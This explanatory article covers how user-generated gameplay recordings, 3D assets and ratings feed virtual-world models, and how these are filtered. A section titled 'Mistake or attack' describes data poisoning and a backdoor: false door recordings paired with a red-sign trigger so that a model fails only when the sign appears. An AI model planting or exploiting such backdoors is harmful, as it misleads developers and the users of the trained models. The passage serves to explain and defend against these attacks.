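# Data quality and poisoning in user-generated content used to train virtual-world models

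## What are virtual-world models, and what do users contribute to them?

A virtual-world model is a machine-learning model that generates virtual worlds or parts of them, predicts what will happen in them, or acts inside them. Such a model can build a castle from a sentence, draw the next moment of a game as a player moves, or play the game. Developers train these models on very large numbers of examples, many of them from users of games and building platforms. User-generated content is anything those users make or leave behind there, including objects, worlds, scripts, recordings and records of play.

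Hardly any of this material was created to train models. A user uploads a door, for example, because a game needs one. Some uploads are broken, mislabelled or copied, and some activity comes from automated accounts. Someone who knows that a company trains on uploads can also submit files to change the resulting model. Records of play also feed a platform's analytics, the statistics its staff use to judge what users like, so fake activity can mislead staff and distort the models.

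Roblox, a platform where users build 3D games for other users to play, is a useful example because the company develops several kinds of virtual-world model and publishes rules about the data it trains them on. It is also large, with a peak of 45 million simultaneous users in August 2025, according to ByteByteGo's *Inside Roblox's Bet on World Models*.

### Generators, world models and agents

A 3D object generator turns a written request into a shape. Roblox announced its generator, Cube, in Roblox's *[Beta] Cube 3D Generation Tools and APIs for Creators* as a model with 1.8 billion parameters. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Roblox explains that Cube similarly predicts the next "shape token" until it has a complete object. Roblox's Foundation AI team (2025) describes in *Cube* how a shape becomes tokens. Software samples 8,192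 points from the object's surface, and a neural network compresses them into 512 codes, each drawn from a fixed list of 16,384. A second network turns the codes back into a solid shape.

In February 2026, Roblox added what it calls 4D generation, which makes generated objects functional (Roblox, 2026). For example, a template divides a car into a body and four wheels, and the system fits scripts to the parts so that a player can get in and drive. Players generated more than 160,000 objects this way during early access.

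A world model predicts how an environment will change, usually given an action. An interactive video world model shows that prediction as the next frame of a video. When the player presses the forward key, for example, the next frame shows the view from one step further on. Google DeepMind unveiled its current model, Genie 4, on 27 October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*, it can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit of its predecessor. Eligible subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan have had access since 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). The original Genie learned from unlabelled video, so the choice of clips mattered a great deal.

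Roblox showed research of the same kind on 5 February 2026 under the name "real-time dreaming". The model produced playable video from a text or image prompt at 16 frames per second and a resolution of 832 by 480, according to the company's post, which GamesRadar+'s *Roblox brags about its experimental AI tech* reproduces. By April the company had moved towards a hybrid design called Roblox Reality (Roblox, 2026). A video model by itself has no durable memory of the world, so a room may have changed when the player looks away and back. In the hybrid, a conventional game engine tracks where everything is and enforces the rules, while the video model adds realistic detail to the engine's plain picture. The video model did not yet run in real time. This division limits what bad training data can affect. If the video model had learned something false about doors, a door might look wrong, but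 the engine would still determine whether it was shut.

Agents and planners act in a world rather than generate it. For example, Google DeepMind trained SIMA, its game-playing agent, partly on recordings of people playing. SIMA may eventually learn from other models' output too. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports that, according to DeepMind, worlds like those Genie 4 generates could be used to train agents such as SIMA.

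### How a model uses a record of play

Suppose that a character stands two steps from a closed door and wants to get through it. The state is the situation at one moment, here the distance to the door and whether it is open. The character can take one of two actions, "forward" or "open". A transition is one training record for a world model: a state, an action and the state that followed. Four transitions describe this small world:

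| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| two steps away, closed | forward | one step away, closed |
| one step away, closed | forward | one step away, closed (the character bumps into the door) |
| one step away, closed | open | one step away, open |
| one step away, open | forward | in the doorway |

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. A good policy here would be to walk forward until the door is within reach, open it if it is closed, and walk on. An agent can learn such a rule by imitating what recorded players did in each state. It can also plan, by trying out sequences of actions in the world model before taking any of them in the game. If the door is closed, the plan "forward, forward, forward" leaves the character blocked by it, while "forward, open, forward" ends in the doorway, so the planner chooses the second.

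*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of safety research on these systems, states the idea formally. The environment follows a process p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), which gives the probability of each possible next state when the agent takes action aₜ in state sₜ. The agent rarely sees the whole state, so the model compresses the history hₜ of past observations and actions into an internal state zₜ. From zₜ and the action, the model predicts the next internal state, the next observation and the reward. A planner repeats that prediction over sequences of H actions and compares the results.

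If the table also contains a false record in which a character one step from a closed door moves forward and ends up in the doorway, a model that learns it will predict that characters can walk through closed doors. The plan "forward, forward" then appears to succeed in two moves instead of three, so a planner looking for the shortest route will choose it, but in the real game the character will walk into the door. Wang and colleagues describe the general problem that optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically.

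An agent can also train on the world model's predictions, a method researchers call learning from imagination. Wang and colleagues point out that the resulting policy may retain biases it picked up from the model even if it never uses the model again after training.

### What users supply

Different models need different parts of what users produce. The table gives the usual match.

| Kind of data | Example | What it can train |
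|---|---|---|
| Gameplay video | a screen recording of a race | interactive video world models; agents that imitate players |
| Action logs | key presses and avatar positions, with times | world models that respond to actions; agents and planners |
| 3D objects | a door, a hat, a car | generators of 3D objects |
| Scripts | code that opens a door when a player approaches | coding assistants; generators of working objects |
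| Maps and scans | the layout of a town; a phone scan of a room | scene generators; world models that represent space in 3D |
| Chat | text and voice messages | moderation filters, translation, characters that converse |
| Ratings and reports | a thumbs-up; a complaint about an item | fine-tuning; moderation and recommendation systems |

Video and action logs are most useful together. A video can show that a character turned left, but not whether the player pressed a key, a collision knocked the character sideways or the game took over the camera. A log supplies the missing action if its timestamps match the video's. If the log runs half a second late, the training data pairs actions with the wrong results.

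The data in the lower rows of the table mostly feeds systems around the virtual-world model rather than the model itself. In a post on its terms of use, Roblox (2024) said that user content would train its generative tools and also internal systems, such as those for safety, moderation, search and discovery. A false report can therefore do harm indirectly if a moderation system trained on it later helps decide which objects enter a training set.

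### From upload to trained model

A user might model a wooden door and offer it for free in the Creator Store, Roblox's marketplace for game parts. The user could already introduce errors at this stage by calling the door a "gate", leaving out its back face, making it as tall as a house, or uploading somebody else's work.

A developer then collects the door along with assets from other sources, such as Objaverse, a public collection of 3D objects that Cube's developers also used. Developers can collect material without its makers' agreement. The 3D-modelling site Open3DLab accuses Roblox of taking 145.5 gigabytes of files, probably for AI training, though the site concedes that it cannot prove this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Roblox accused of downloading 145GB of 3D assets, including adult content*. Roblox denies this, according to Qué!'s *Roblox habría descargado 145 GB de modelos 3D,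 contenido adulto incluido* (2026).

The next step is filtering. Roblox's *AI data sharing* lists the removal of duplicates, classification, and filters for safety and privacy. Roblox has described its script filters in more detail. One discards any script that contains personal information, such as an email address, and another looks for malicious code. A third excludes scripts with rare tokens, so that the model learns common patterns instead of one creator's inventions. A fourth removes code that is too simple or too convoluted. Each filter can discard good data or let bad data through. The rare-token filter, for example, protects a creator's original work, but it will also discard good code that happens to be unusual, and it can pass a faulty script that uses only common tokens.

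The door also needs a label, so Cube's developers rendered each of their assets from several angles and had GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, write captions from the pictures. Because the captions come from the pictures, the uploader's careless word "gate" does little harm, but the captioning model can mistakenly call a plain door a panel. The team also centred every object and rescaled it to fit the same box. This corrects the door as tall as a house, but it also removes the difference in size between a barn door and the door of a doll's house. When Roblox launched Cube, it listed as a limitation that users must adjust an object's scale themselves.

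During training, the model adjusts its weights to predict the door's shape tokens slightly better from the caption. One upload among 1.5 million normally has little effect on the weights, but repeated copies have more, which is one reason to remove duplicates. After Cube's release, a creator on Roblox's forum asked it for a dragon head and posted the result, which looked like a near copy of Roblox's own classic dragon heads. This anecdote illustrates how particular training items can be recognizable in the output.

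Users make another kind of contribution to fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, newer dataset. Roblox's *Review Your Generative AI Data Sharing Preferences* (2024) explains that users' prompts and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the company's AI tools help it fine-tune those tools. A careless or dishonest rating is an error in this data, even if the rated object is perfect. Because the fine-tuning set is smaller, each bad item makes up a larger share of it.

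Finally, the model goes into use. For models that learn from scripts, Roblox first runs automated tests and then a trial in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. If key measures improve, the company releases the new version more widely. The trial can catch a general decline in quality, but a fault that appears only in rare circumstances may not show up in the averages. The model's output may also become training data. Objects that creators generate with Cube in Studio, Roblox's editing program, go into their inventories, and from there can reach other games and perhaps a later training set.

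### Mistake or attack

Low-quality data is wrong, irrelevant or misleading, but nobody intended it to harm the model. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The difference is the contributor's intention, which is not recorded in the file.

A recording of a character walking through a closed door may have an innocent explanation. The server may have opened the door while a slow connection kept showing it closed on the player's screen, or the game may have had a collision bug that day. But an attacker who wanted a world model to treat closed doors as passable could submit an identical recording, so no one can tell the two cases apart from the file alone. The evidence that might distinguish them is mostly in the recording's provenance, the record of where it came from, who supplied it and how it was changed.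 Provenance might show, for instance, that forty new accounts sent similar clips on the same afternoon, or that every affected clip comes from one game with a known bug.

A backdoor is harder to notice. It is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. The attacker might put a small red sign beside the door in every false recording and leave closed doors solid in all the others. A model that learned the association would predict correctly in ordinary tests and go wrong only where there was a red sign. The same pattern can arise by accident. If one builder decorates every game with red signs and also writes faulty door scripts, the recordings will link the sign with the error.

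The cause often makes no difference to cleaning the dataset, since a developer who wants solid doors should remove the false transition either way. But the developer should then repair the recording software if the cause was a bug, or search everything else the same people submitted if it was an attack. Wang and colleagues treat failures without an attacker separately from deliberate manipulation because attribution depends on the difference.

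### What Roblox says about its sources

Roblox trained Cube on 1.5 million 3D assets from licensed datasets, public datasets and the free part of its Creator Store. In its launch announcement, the company said the training data did not include "experience data", meaning the contents of users' games. Its current disclosure, published under California's AB 2013, is broader because it covers all the generative systems Roblox offers to the public. It lists openly licensed repositories, data from commercial suppliers, user activity, the work of creators who have not opted out, synthetic data, and the output of annotation services and other contractors. Roblox reports that some of the datasets contain more than 3 million distinct assets.

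Roblox creators' control over sharing their work for AI training depends on what the work is and when they published it. For games, avatar items and paid store assets, sharing is off by default for items published before 10 July 2024 and on by default for newer ones; creators can change the setting for each item. A shared game includes its scripts. Free store assets have no such setting, according to the 23 June 2026 version of Roblox's *AI data sharing*. The Cube paper nevertheless describes the free assets in its dataset as "opted in for training", which seems to have meant only that creators left them in the store. In 2024 Roblox told creators that they could withdraw free items before training began on 10 September, but that copies already placed in other people's games might still be used for training. The company also said at the time that it would not train generative models on plugins,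 audio or video, and that creators under 13 would not have the option to share.

When a creator stops sharing an item, Roblox promises to remove it from the training dataset within 30 days and to update the affected models within 365 days. Roblox retrains periodically on fresh data and has said that the next round of models leaves out whatever creators have withdrawn. On that timetable, a model could keep reproducing a withdrawn or faulty object for most of a year.

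The sharing switches apply to things that creators publish, and none of them covers records of play, such as a player's movements through somebody else's game. Kotaku's *Roblox Advertises AI Tools That Immediately Rip Off Clair Obscur* quotes Roblox as saying that it trained the dreaming model on a mixture "including proprietary Roblox 3D avatar/world interaction data". The demonstration closely resembled the commercial game *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, which suggests but does not prove that the mixture also included footage from outside Roblox. According to GamesBeat's *Roblox wants its upcoming Roblox Reality product to balance generative AI*, senior vice president Anupam Singh said that the later video model in Roblox Reality was based on open-source video models and "internet-scale video data".

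The privacy policy that Roblox (2026) put into effect on 30 April allows the company, where the law permits, to use posted content "for training" or to improve its filters, but does not specify AI training or name a kind of model. Roblox may also use voice recordings to "inform training and product improvement". In the European Economic Area, it may do so only with the user's consent, and may not use recordings from private servers. Roblox says it does not store the physical movements of players who use virtual-reality headsets. It collects the state of a player's game to detect violations of its terms, but more general clauses let it use personal information to improve its service and to "research relevant technologies".

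The default sharing setting may also affect data quality. In reply to the 2024 announcement, one creator predicted that knowledgeable developers would mostly opt out while novices left sharing on, and asked how Roblox would keep its AI tools from getting worse as a result. The script filters partly address this by discarding code that is too simple, but they cannot replace expert work that its owners withhold. Roblox gave no figures with the announcement on who opts out.

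## How do flawed gameplay recordings damage a model, and how are they cleaned?

People who post gameplay videos edit them for viewers. They put their own faces in a corner, cut out the dull stretches, add a logo and talk over the action. Developers collect these videos because there are so many of them. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, estimated that they could gather more than a million hours for Minecraft alone. A model trained on such videos learns the added faces, logos and commentary along with the game.

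### What a model learns from each fault

An interactive video world model is trained to predict the whole picture, including anything a streamer has overlaid on the game. The table lists the likely effects of common faults.

| Fault | What a model can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Menu or loading screen | the world can give way to a list of options, and the direction keys then move a cursor |
| Streamer's face, logo or watermark | game worlds have a moving face or a logo in one corner |
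| Health bar, map or score | bars and numbers are part of the scenery, even in games without them |
| Cut | one step forward can take the player to a different place |
| Frozen frames | the world sometimes stops, whatever the player presses |
| Missing or wrong action label | a key has the effect of another key, or none |
| Speech that does not match the picture | a word refers to whatever happened to be on screen |

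Most of these entries are inferences from how the models train. Researchers have usually measured the faults together. *GameVerse* (He, Peng and colleagues, 2026), for example, set separate limits for overlays, freezes and camera jitter when building a dataset from YouTube gameplay, but did not measure what each fault does to a model.

Narration that doesn't match the video is a problem for a model that has to connect words with events. In *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023), Jiang, Yue and colleagues started with a public collection of more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos. Narrators often talked about things that were not on screen, and a short clip could jump from chopping a tree to switching items in the inventory. The team transcribed the speech again, kept passages that named important objects, split the clips where the scene changed, and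 then kept the half of the clips whose words and pictures matched best. A model trained on the resulting 640,000 clips performed as well as MineCLIP, an earlier model whose exact training set is not public. The model became more useful for training agents when the team also accounted for how large the named object appeared on screen.

A recording can also mislead a model without containing any error. Minecraft players press nothing and leave the mouse still about 35% of the time, for instance while they wait for something in the game to finish. Early versions of OpenAI's Minecraft agent did nothing far more often, frequently in over 95% of their actions. One likely reason is that standing still leaves the picture unchanged, which leads the agent to stand still again. When Baker and colleagues removed idle frames from the training data, the agents crafted more items. Removing only pauses of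 three frames or longer worked slightly better than removing every idle frame.

### Genie's 55 million clips

In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained the first version of the model on public videos of 2D platform games, which they first selected by keyword. The title had to contain words related to platform games, and the title or description had to include an action word such as "speedrun" or "playthrough". They excluded videos with words such as "movie" or "unboxing" in the title. They then cut the remaining videos into 55 million 16-second clips, or about 244,000 hours of footage.

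The team noticed that the many poor clips made the model worse, so they rated 10,000 videos by hand from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). A good video showed clear gameplay without distractions such as menus or streamers' faces. The rating took about ten hours in total, or less than four seconds per video. The team then trained a small image-recognition network, with 11 million parameters, to distinguish the 5s from the 1s, leaving out videos rated 2, 3 or 4. They filtered the 55 million clips using a rule based on the network's classification and its confidence, which kept about 6.8 million clips, or 30,000 hours.

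To test whether filtering helped, the team trained one 580-million-parameter model on all 55 million clips and another on the filtered set, then compared their Fréchet video distance. For this measure, a separate network turns each clip into a list of numbers, and software compares the average and spread of those numbers in generated and real video. A lower distance means a closer resemblance. The model trained on all the clips scored 61.4, while the model trained on the filtered set scored 54.8, about 11% lower, even though it was trained on only one-eighth as many clips.

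This is good evidence that the discarded clips, on balance, made the generated video look worse. It is weaker evidence about how the generated worlds behave, because the comparison left out the team's separate measure of how strongly a player's actions affect the picture. The distance also depends on the real videos used as the reference. If those are clean, a model that sometimes draws a menu will score worse for that reason alone.

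Clean video may have mattered for Genie for another reason. The videos came without any record of which buttons players pressed, so one part of the model learned to summarise the change between two frames as one of eight "latent actions". When a person plays in a generated world, their buttons select among the same eight, some of which turned out to mean left, right and jump. In principle, any other large change between frames, such as a menu sliding in or a streamer leaning forward, could take up a latent action that should have stood for a movement.

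### How labelling errors spread

OpenAI's Video PreTraining dealt with missing actions differently because its agent was meant to play Minecraft with an ordinary mouse and keyboard, and so had to learn real key presses. Baker and colleagues paid contractors to play while software recorded the screen and their inputs. The researchers used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which estimates from a video what the player did at each moment.

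Inferring a player's actions from a recording is easier than playing, because the inverse dynamics model uses later frames as well as earlier ones. If the inventory is open in the next frame, the player has probably just pressed the inventory key. An agent must choose its action before the next frame exists. With the same amount of data, the inverse dynamics model learned its task far better than an agent learned to play, and the team put the difference in data efficiency at about a factor of 100.

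The team then searched the web for Minecraft videos and found about 270,000 hours. Five paid workers sorted 8,800 still frames into three groups: survival play with nothing added to the screen, survival play with additions such as a logo or a face, and everything else. A classifier trained on these labels checked three frames per second of each video, and the team kept clean stretches of at least five seconds. This left about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model labelled them all, and the agent learned to imitate the labelled play.

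To test the filter, the team trained two small agents with the same amount of computing power, one on 14,785 hours of unfiltered video from the opening minutes of games and one on 2,094 filtered hours. The agent trained on filtered video made about ten times as many crafting tables, and it made some wooden tools, which the other agent never did. Unlike the Genie comparison, this test measures the effect on what an agent can do. But it doesn't separate the effects of different faults, because the filter removed other game modes along with logos and faces. The team expected a large enough agent to do well even on unfiltered video, and presented filtering mainly as a way to save computing power.

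On contractor recordings outside its training data, the inverse dynamics model inferred key presses with 90.6% accuracy and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement. Minecraft runs at 20 frames a second in this set-up, so that means roughly two wrong key labels per second if the errors are evenly spread. Accuracy may well be lower on web videos, because streamers use different settings and the contractors all used the same ones, but this can't be checked because nobody recorded the streamers' keys.

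In training, the agent's policy π minimises

−Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ),

where oₜ is the frame at time t and aₜ is the action that the inverse dynamics model has inferred from the whole video. The formula treats aₜ as the truth. If the labels are wrong at random, correct labels for similar situations outnumber them and the policy still learns the right action. Repeated errors are worse. Suppose that the inverse dynamics model reads "swim up" as "walk back" whenever the character is in a river. The agent will then learn to walk back in rivers. Since 1,962 hours of contractor play determined the labels for 70,000 hours of video, a gap in each recorded hour could affect about 36 hours of training data.

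Baker and colleagues measured how label quality affects the agent. They trained inverse dynamics models on increasing amounts of contractor play, used each one to label the same videos, and trained a new agent on each set of labels. When the labeling model was trained on less than 10 hours of play, the agents crafted nothing. They made crafting tables only when it was trained on 50 hours or more. Beyond about 100 hours, which would have cost around $2,000 to collect, the agents improved little or not at all. For basic crafting, then, labels have to reach a certain quality, after which the remaining errors do little visible damage. The experiment does not cover rare actions, which have fewer correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones.

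Additional training on web videos of the early game, with inferred labels, multiplied the main agent's output of crafting tables by 2.5. Additional training on recordings of contractors building houses, labelled with their real key presses, multiplied it by 213, and the agent began to make stone tools. Better labels may explain part of this difference, but they cannot explain all of it, because the contractor recordings also showed people working steadily at one task.

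Some developers infer actions from movement alone, so they miss key presses that don't move the character. *Matrix-Game 3.0* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model from the company Skywork AI, whose developers record commercial games automatically. Their software uses the change in a character's position between frames to work out which of eight directions it moved in. In the earlier example, the character stands one step from a closed door and the player presses "forward". The character does not move, so a label based only on movement would show that no direction key was pressed. The model would then learn from this recording only that nothing happens when no key is pressed, instead of learning that closed doors are solid.

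### The same clips with and without overlays

Genie's and OpenAI's comparisons changed many things about the training data at once, but a pilot experiment from August 2026 changed only the interface. Shen, Jin and Chen (2026), in *GAME2WORLD Engine*, collected 5,442 gameplay clips without any interface and copied each one. Their software pasted health bars, maps, messages, watermarks and similar items onto the copies, using a library of 5,132 elements cut from real games. They then fine-tuned one copy of Wan2.1, a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters, on each set.

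VideoReward, an automatic tool for rating video quality, scored both the training clips and the generated videos. Higher scores are better, and scores can be negative. The tool gives separate scores for visual quality, motion quality and what the paper calls temporal alignment.

| | Visual quality | Motion quality | Alignment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training clips, clean | −0.877 | −0.644 | 0.499 | −1.022 |
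| Training clips, with overlays | −0.807 | −0.704 | 0.450 | −1.061 |
| Generated after training on clean clips | −0.643 | −0.298 | 1.008 | 0.068 |
| Generated after training on overlaid clips | −0.661 | −0.367 | 1.018 | −0.009 |
| Reported change in generated video, clean against overlaid | +2.7% | +18.8% | −1.0% | +6.83% |

Most of the improvement came from motion, which rose 18.8%. Visual quality rose 2.7% and alignment fell 1.0%, but the table gives no error margins, so either of these smaller changes could be due to chance. The headline figure of 6.83% is the average of these three percentages, not the change in the overall score. That score rose from −0.009 to 0.068, and a percentage change means little when the starting value is so close to zero.

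A second set of measurements describes the training clips themselves.

| | Clarity | Aesthetic quality | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 69.254 | 6.109 | 16.392 |
| With overlays | 70.260 | 5.626 | 15.706 |
| Difference, clean against overlaid | −1.43% | +8.59% | +4.36% |

The clips with overlays scored higher for clarity, and Shen and colleagues suggest that the measure favours sharp text and graphics. VideoReward also scored the overlaid clips higher for visual quality, but the generator trained on them produced slightly worse-looking video. A developer who filtered clips by these two scores alone could therefore end up favouring those that show the interface.

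The experiment supports removing overlays from the training data of video generators. It is weaker evidence for interactive world models, because the generator worked from text and took no actions from a player, and the team describes it as a stand-in. The overlays were also artificial. In a real game, the health bar reflects the state of the world, dropping when an enemy hits the character. The pasted bars had no such connection to the scene, which may have made them more harmful than real ones. OpenAI's Minecraft filter, by contrast, kept the game's hearts and hunger bar, and the workers used them to recognise survival play. It makes sense to keep those bars in the training data for an agent that will see them when it plays.

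The team also built GameCleaner, a program that erases overlays and fills in the scene behind them, so developers can repair a clip instead of discarding it. On a scale where 100 means every element disappeared without visible damage, the standard version scored 95 on artificial overlays but 49 on real footage. A version that also received a reference image scored 80 on real footage. The filled-in areas are estimates, and the team warns that they may be poor behind large, opaque panels.

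### A pipeline with 14 checks

A current example of filtering comes from ABot-World-0, a world model that generates 720p video on a single desktop graphics card as the player presses keys. The ABot-World Team trained it on footage from commercial games, simulations and the internet (*Infinite Interactive World Rollout on a Single Desktop GPU*, 2026). Every clip goes through a three-stage pipeline with 14 fixed checks, supplemented by a vision-language model, which can answer questions about a video. The checks that need less computation run first, so that the more demanding ones have less to process.

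The first stage of cleaning checks the files. Each game recording consists of a video and a matching file of actions, so the software checks that both exist and have the same number of frames. It also checks for the wrong resolution and dropped frames, and it rejects any clip that fails any of these checks. This strictness is reasonable because a single lost frame can misalign every later action with the video.

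The second stage examines the content. The vision-language model checks for interface overlays, loading screens, pop-ups and rendering errors. Geometric checks test for a sudden vertical jump, which suggests that the character has sunk through the ground, and for a camera that passes through solid objects. The software uses signals from the game to cut out character deaths, cutscenes and moments when the player reached the edge of the map. Another check compares the recorded actions with the movement on screen. If the character is hard to see in a third-person clip, the software flags the clip but keeps it.

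The third stage keeps every clip, because the team thinks an imperfect one may still contain something worth learning. The software scores how well the actions in each clip agree with the camera's path, and flags the clip if the colours of the screen have shifted. During training, the developers use this information to weight the clips and to decide when to use them. A clip with a weight of 0.5, for instance, has half its usual influence.

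The accuracy of the action labels depends on the source. For games, the software reads the controls from the running program and matches them to the video to within 33 milliseconds, about one frame. For internet video, it estimates how the camera moved, splits the movement into directions and records a key press wherever the movement exceeds a threshold. An error in the estimated path can therefore produce a false key press.

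The team's own software agents recorded the game footage, so the pipeline has not processed users' gameplay recordings. The internet portion consists of material such as driving footage, walking tours and aerial video. Some of the checks would be hard to apply to a streamer's upload because it comes without signals from the game. A program would have to work out from the picture alone when the character died.

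### Thresholds and weighted scores

Matrix-Game 3.0 takes its footage from rendered scenes, automated game recordings and public datasets of real-world video, and filters it by quality ratings and camera motion. A vision-language model rates each clip from 0 to 10 for smoothness of motion, background movement, scene complexity, physical plausibility and overall quality. Each clip's camera path must also pass three filters. The first uses depth estimates to check that successive views fit together in space. The second divides the largest movement between frames by the median movement to detect sudden jumps, and the third removes clips in which the camera is unusually slow or fast. The ratings and filters together remove 20% of the raw data.

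GameVerse started with 4,692 hours of footage from 11,002 YouTube videos and kept 1,655 hours, a loss of about 65%, compared with 20% for Matrix-Game. Some of GameVerse's loss came from removing near-duplicates and clips with unreliable camera paths. The percentages don't show which filter is stricter, because Matrix-Game's team produced much of its footage itself and had already controlled how it was recorded.

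GameVerse gives each clip x an overall quality score

Q(x) = Σₖ wₖ qₖ(x),

where qₖ is the clip's score on one measure, such as visual quality, and wₖ is the weight of that measure. A weighted sum lets a strength make up for a weakness, which is a problem if the weakness is serious. The team therefore added hard limits that no score can offset. A clip fails if, for example:

- detected interface elements cover more than 4% of the picture
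- the picture freezes for more than about two seconds, or for more than 30% of the clip
- the picture is almost black or almost white for more than 15 frames in a row, at five sampled frames per second
- the camera jerks suddenly more than four times a minute

Suppose a clip is scored on picture quality, freedom from overlays and stability, with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and needs a score of at least 0.65. These numbers are invented, but the limits are those of GameVerse.

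| Clip | Picture | Overlays | Stability | Q | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sharp, but freezes for five seconds | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 | rejected for freezing |
| B: slightly blurred throughout | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | kept |
| C: the character dies and the screen stays black for four seconds | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.83 | rejected for darkness |

Clip A's weighted score is 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.75. That would rank it above clip B, although a model could learn from it that the world stops at random, so the hard limit removes it. Clip C has the highest score and no recording fault, but its four seconds of black amount to 20 sampled frames, so the same kind of limit removes it too.

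GameVerse had a similar problem with still cameras. Its motion filter discarded clips in which the picture hardly moved, including some where people or objects moved in front of a still camera. GameVerse later recovered some of these.

He and colleagues also tested the finished dataset, GameVerse, by fine-tuning an existing world model, HY-World 1.5, on about 600 hours of it. All six of their measures of video quality improved. Consistency of the main subject, for instance, rose from 66.92 to 68.45. The test shows that additional training on GameVerse helped, but not what the filtering contributed, because they did not compare the results with training on the same videos unfiltered.

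All these checks concern the quality of pictures, movement and labels, so they would not normally filter out a clean recording made by a bot or a poisoned clip that looks normal.

### Can a filtered model still predict failure?

After a character dies, the player's keys usually do nothing for a few seconds, and then the character reappears somewhere else. A world model trained on such sequences might generate unexplained pauses and jumps, so it makes sense to remove deaths from the recordings. But cutting the death screen can also remove the action that caused the death.

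The effect on the training data is easy to calculate. Let p(s′ | s, a) again be the true probability of the next state s′, and let k(s′) be the probability that the filter keeps a record with that outcome. In the filtered data, the probability becomes

p(s′ | s, a) k(s′) / Σₓ p(x | s, a) k(x),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes x. Suppose that a character who walks onto a shaky bridge crosses it 80% of the time and falls 20% of the time, and that the filter keeps every crossing. If it also keeps one fall in ten, falls make up 0.02 / 0.82 of the remaining records, or about 2.4%. If it keeps none, the bridge appears perfectly safe. Ten times as much video would not help, because the same filter would produce the same proportions. A planner that relied on the resulting model would send its character across.

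Filters aimed at glitches can do this too. A character who falls off a cliff or steps through a portal moves much further between two frames than one who walks, so a limit on sudden changes in position may remove both events. Removing real glitches helps a model meant to generate pleasant worlds to explore, where the ground should always be solid. But a model that stands in for a particular game during testing needs to reproduce that game's bugs.

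Removing the interface can also remove information that helps predict what happens next. Without a health bar, a character with full health may look identical to one who is about to die. The model then has to give the same prediction for both, unless earlier frames reveal the difference.

Despite this filtering, a model might still generate a plausible fall. ABot-World-0 began as a general video generator, which may have learned what a fall looks like from other footage. Filters also miss some deaths and leave near misses in the data. But the model would have little evidence of how often falls happen in a particular place.

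A simple experiment could test directly whether filtering out failures makes a model worse at predicting them. Researchers would train two copies of the model on the same recordings, but with deaths and failed actions removed from one copy's set. They would then compare the copies' predictions for new recordings that lead up to a death, a fall or a locked door. The comparisons reported for Genie measured resemblance to real video, those for Game2World measured the effect of overlays, and those for GameVerse focused on consistency, visual quality and control. None tested the effect of removing failures, so for these models the damage to predictions of failure is inferred from how the filters work.

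Some common measures could hide the damage. GameVerse scores how consistent the main subject's appearance stays, and uses that score both to select training clips and to evaluate the trained models. A character who collapses or vanishes in an explosion is likely to lower the score, so the filter tends to remove clips of such events and the evaluation tends to favour models that never generate them.

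Developers could keep more of these events without keeping the death screens. They could end the clip just after the fatal moment, or label deaths and give them a lower weight, as ABot-World-0's pipeline does with other imperfect clips. They could also record more failures on purpose. The ABot-World Team has a collection system that finds the kinds of scene its model handles badly and sends software agents to record more of them, including situations that are rare in ordinary play. This would help with deaths only if the evaluation included some, since the system would otherwise not detect that the model handles them badly.

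## What goes wrong with uploaded 3D objects and maps?

Most 3D objects in games are meshes, hollow shells made of flat triangles. An image called a texture wraps around the shell and colours it. Makers usually check that an object looks right in their own game, from the angles a player will see, so a door that stands against a wall can lack a back without anyone noticing. The missing back becomes a problem when a developer takes the door out of the game and trains a generator on it.

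Much of what researchers know about such faults comes from Objaverse, a large public dataset of 818,000 models that about 160,000 people had uploaded to Sketchfab, a site for sharing and selling 3D work (Deitke, Schwenk and colleagues, 2022). *GT23D-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for text-to-3D generators, found fragmented objects, poor scans, missing textures and meaningless shapes among these models.

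The same uploads are also unusually varied. Deitke and colleagues trained one generator on 816 bags from Objaverse and another on 83 bags from ShapeNet, an older and more uniform collection. Crowdworkers judged the Objaverse generator's bags more diverse 91% of the time. The larger training set may explain part of that advantage, but a strict filter could still remove some of the variety that makes uploads useful.

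### Broken shapes

Cube's shape network learns to predict whether points in space lie inside or outside an object. For a door model with a closed surface, every point has a clear answer. If the back of the door is missing, no surface separates the inside from the air behind it, so the answer depends on the software that prepares the data.

*AssetGen* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to handle gaps in meshes for Meta's generator, which turns a picture into a 3D object. The software divides the space around an object into small cubes and fills it from the edges, as water would fill a tank. Cubes that stay dry count as the inside. If the mesh has a gap, the water leaks in and the software treats solid material as empty space. To prevent this, the software thickens the surface before filling the space, which closes small gaps. The thickened layer would make the object slightly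 too large, so the software then assigns each cube in that layer to the inside or the outside according to its neighbours. The method can close a crack, but it probably can't replace the whole back of a door.

Some shapes are not worth repairing. *SAM 3D* (2025), which presents a model that reconstructs objects from photographs, treats bad meshes as potentially harmful even in a very large training set. It removes shapes with almost no volume, flat sheets, and meshes with stray fragments far from the main body. It uses these rules because the usual aesthetic score mostly rewards attractive surfaces and can miss bad geometry.

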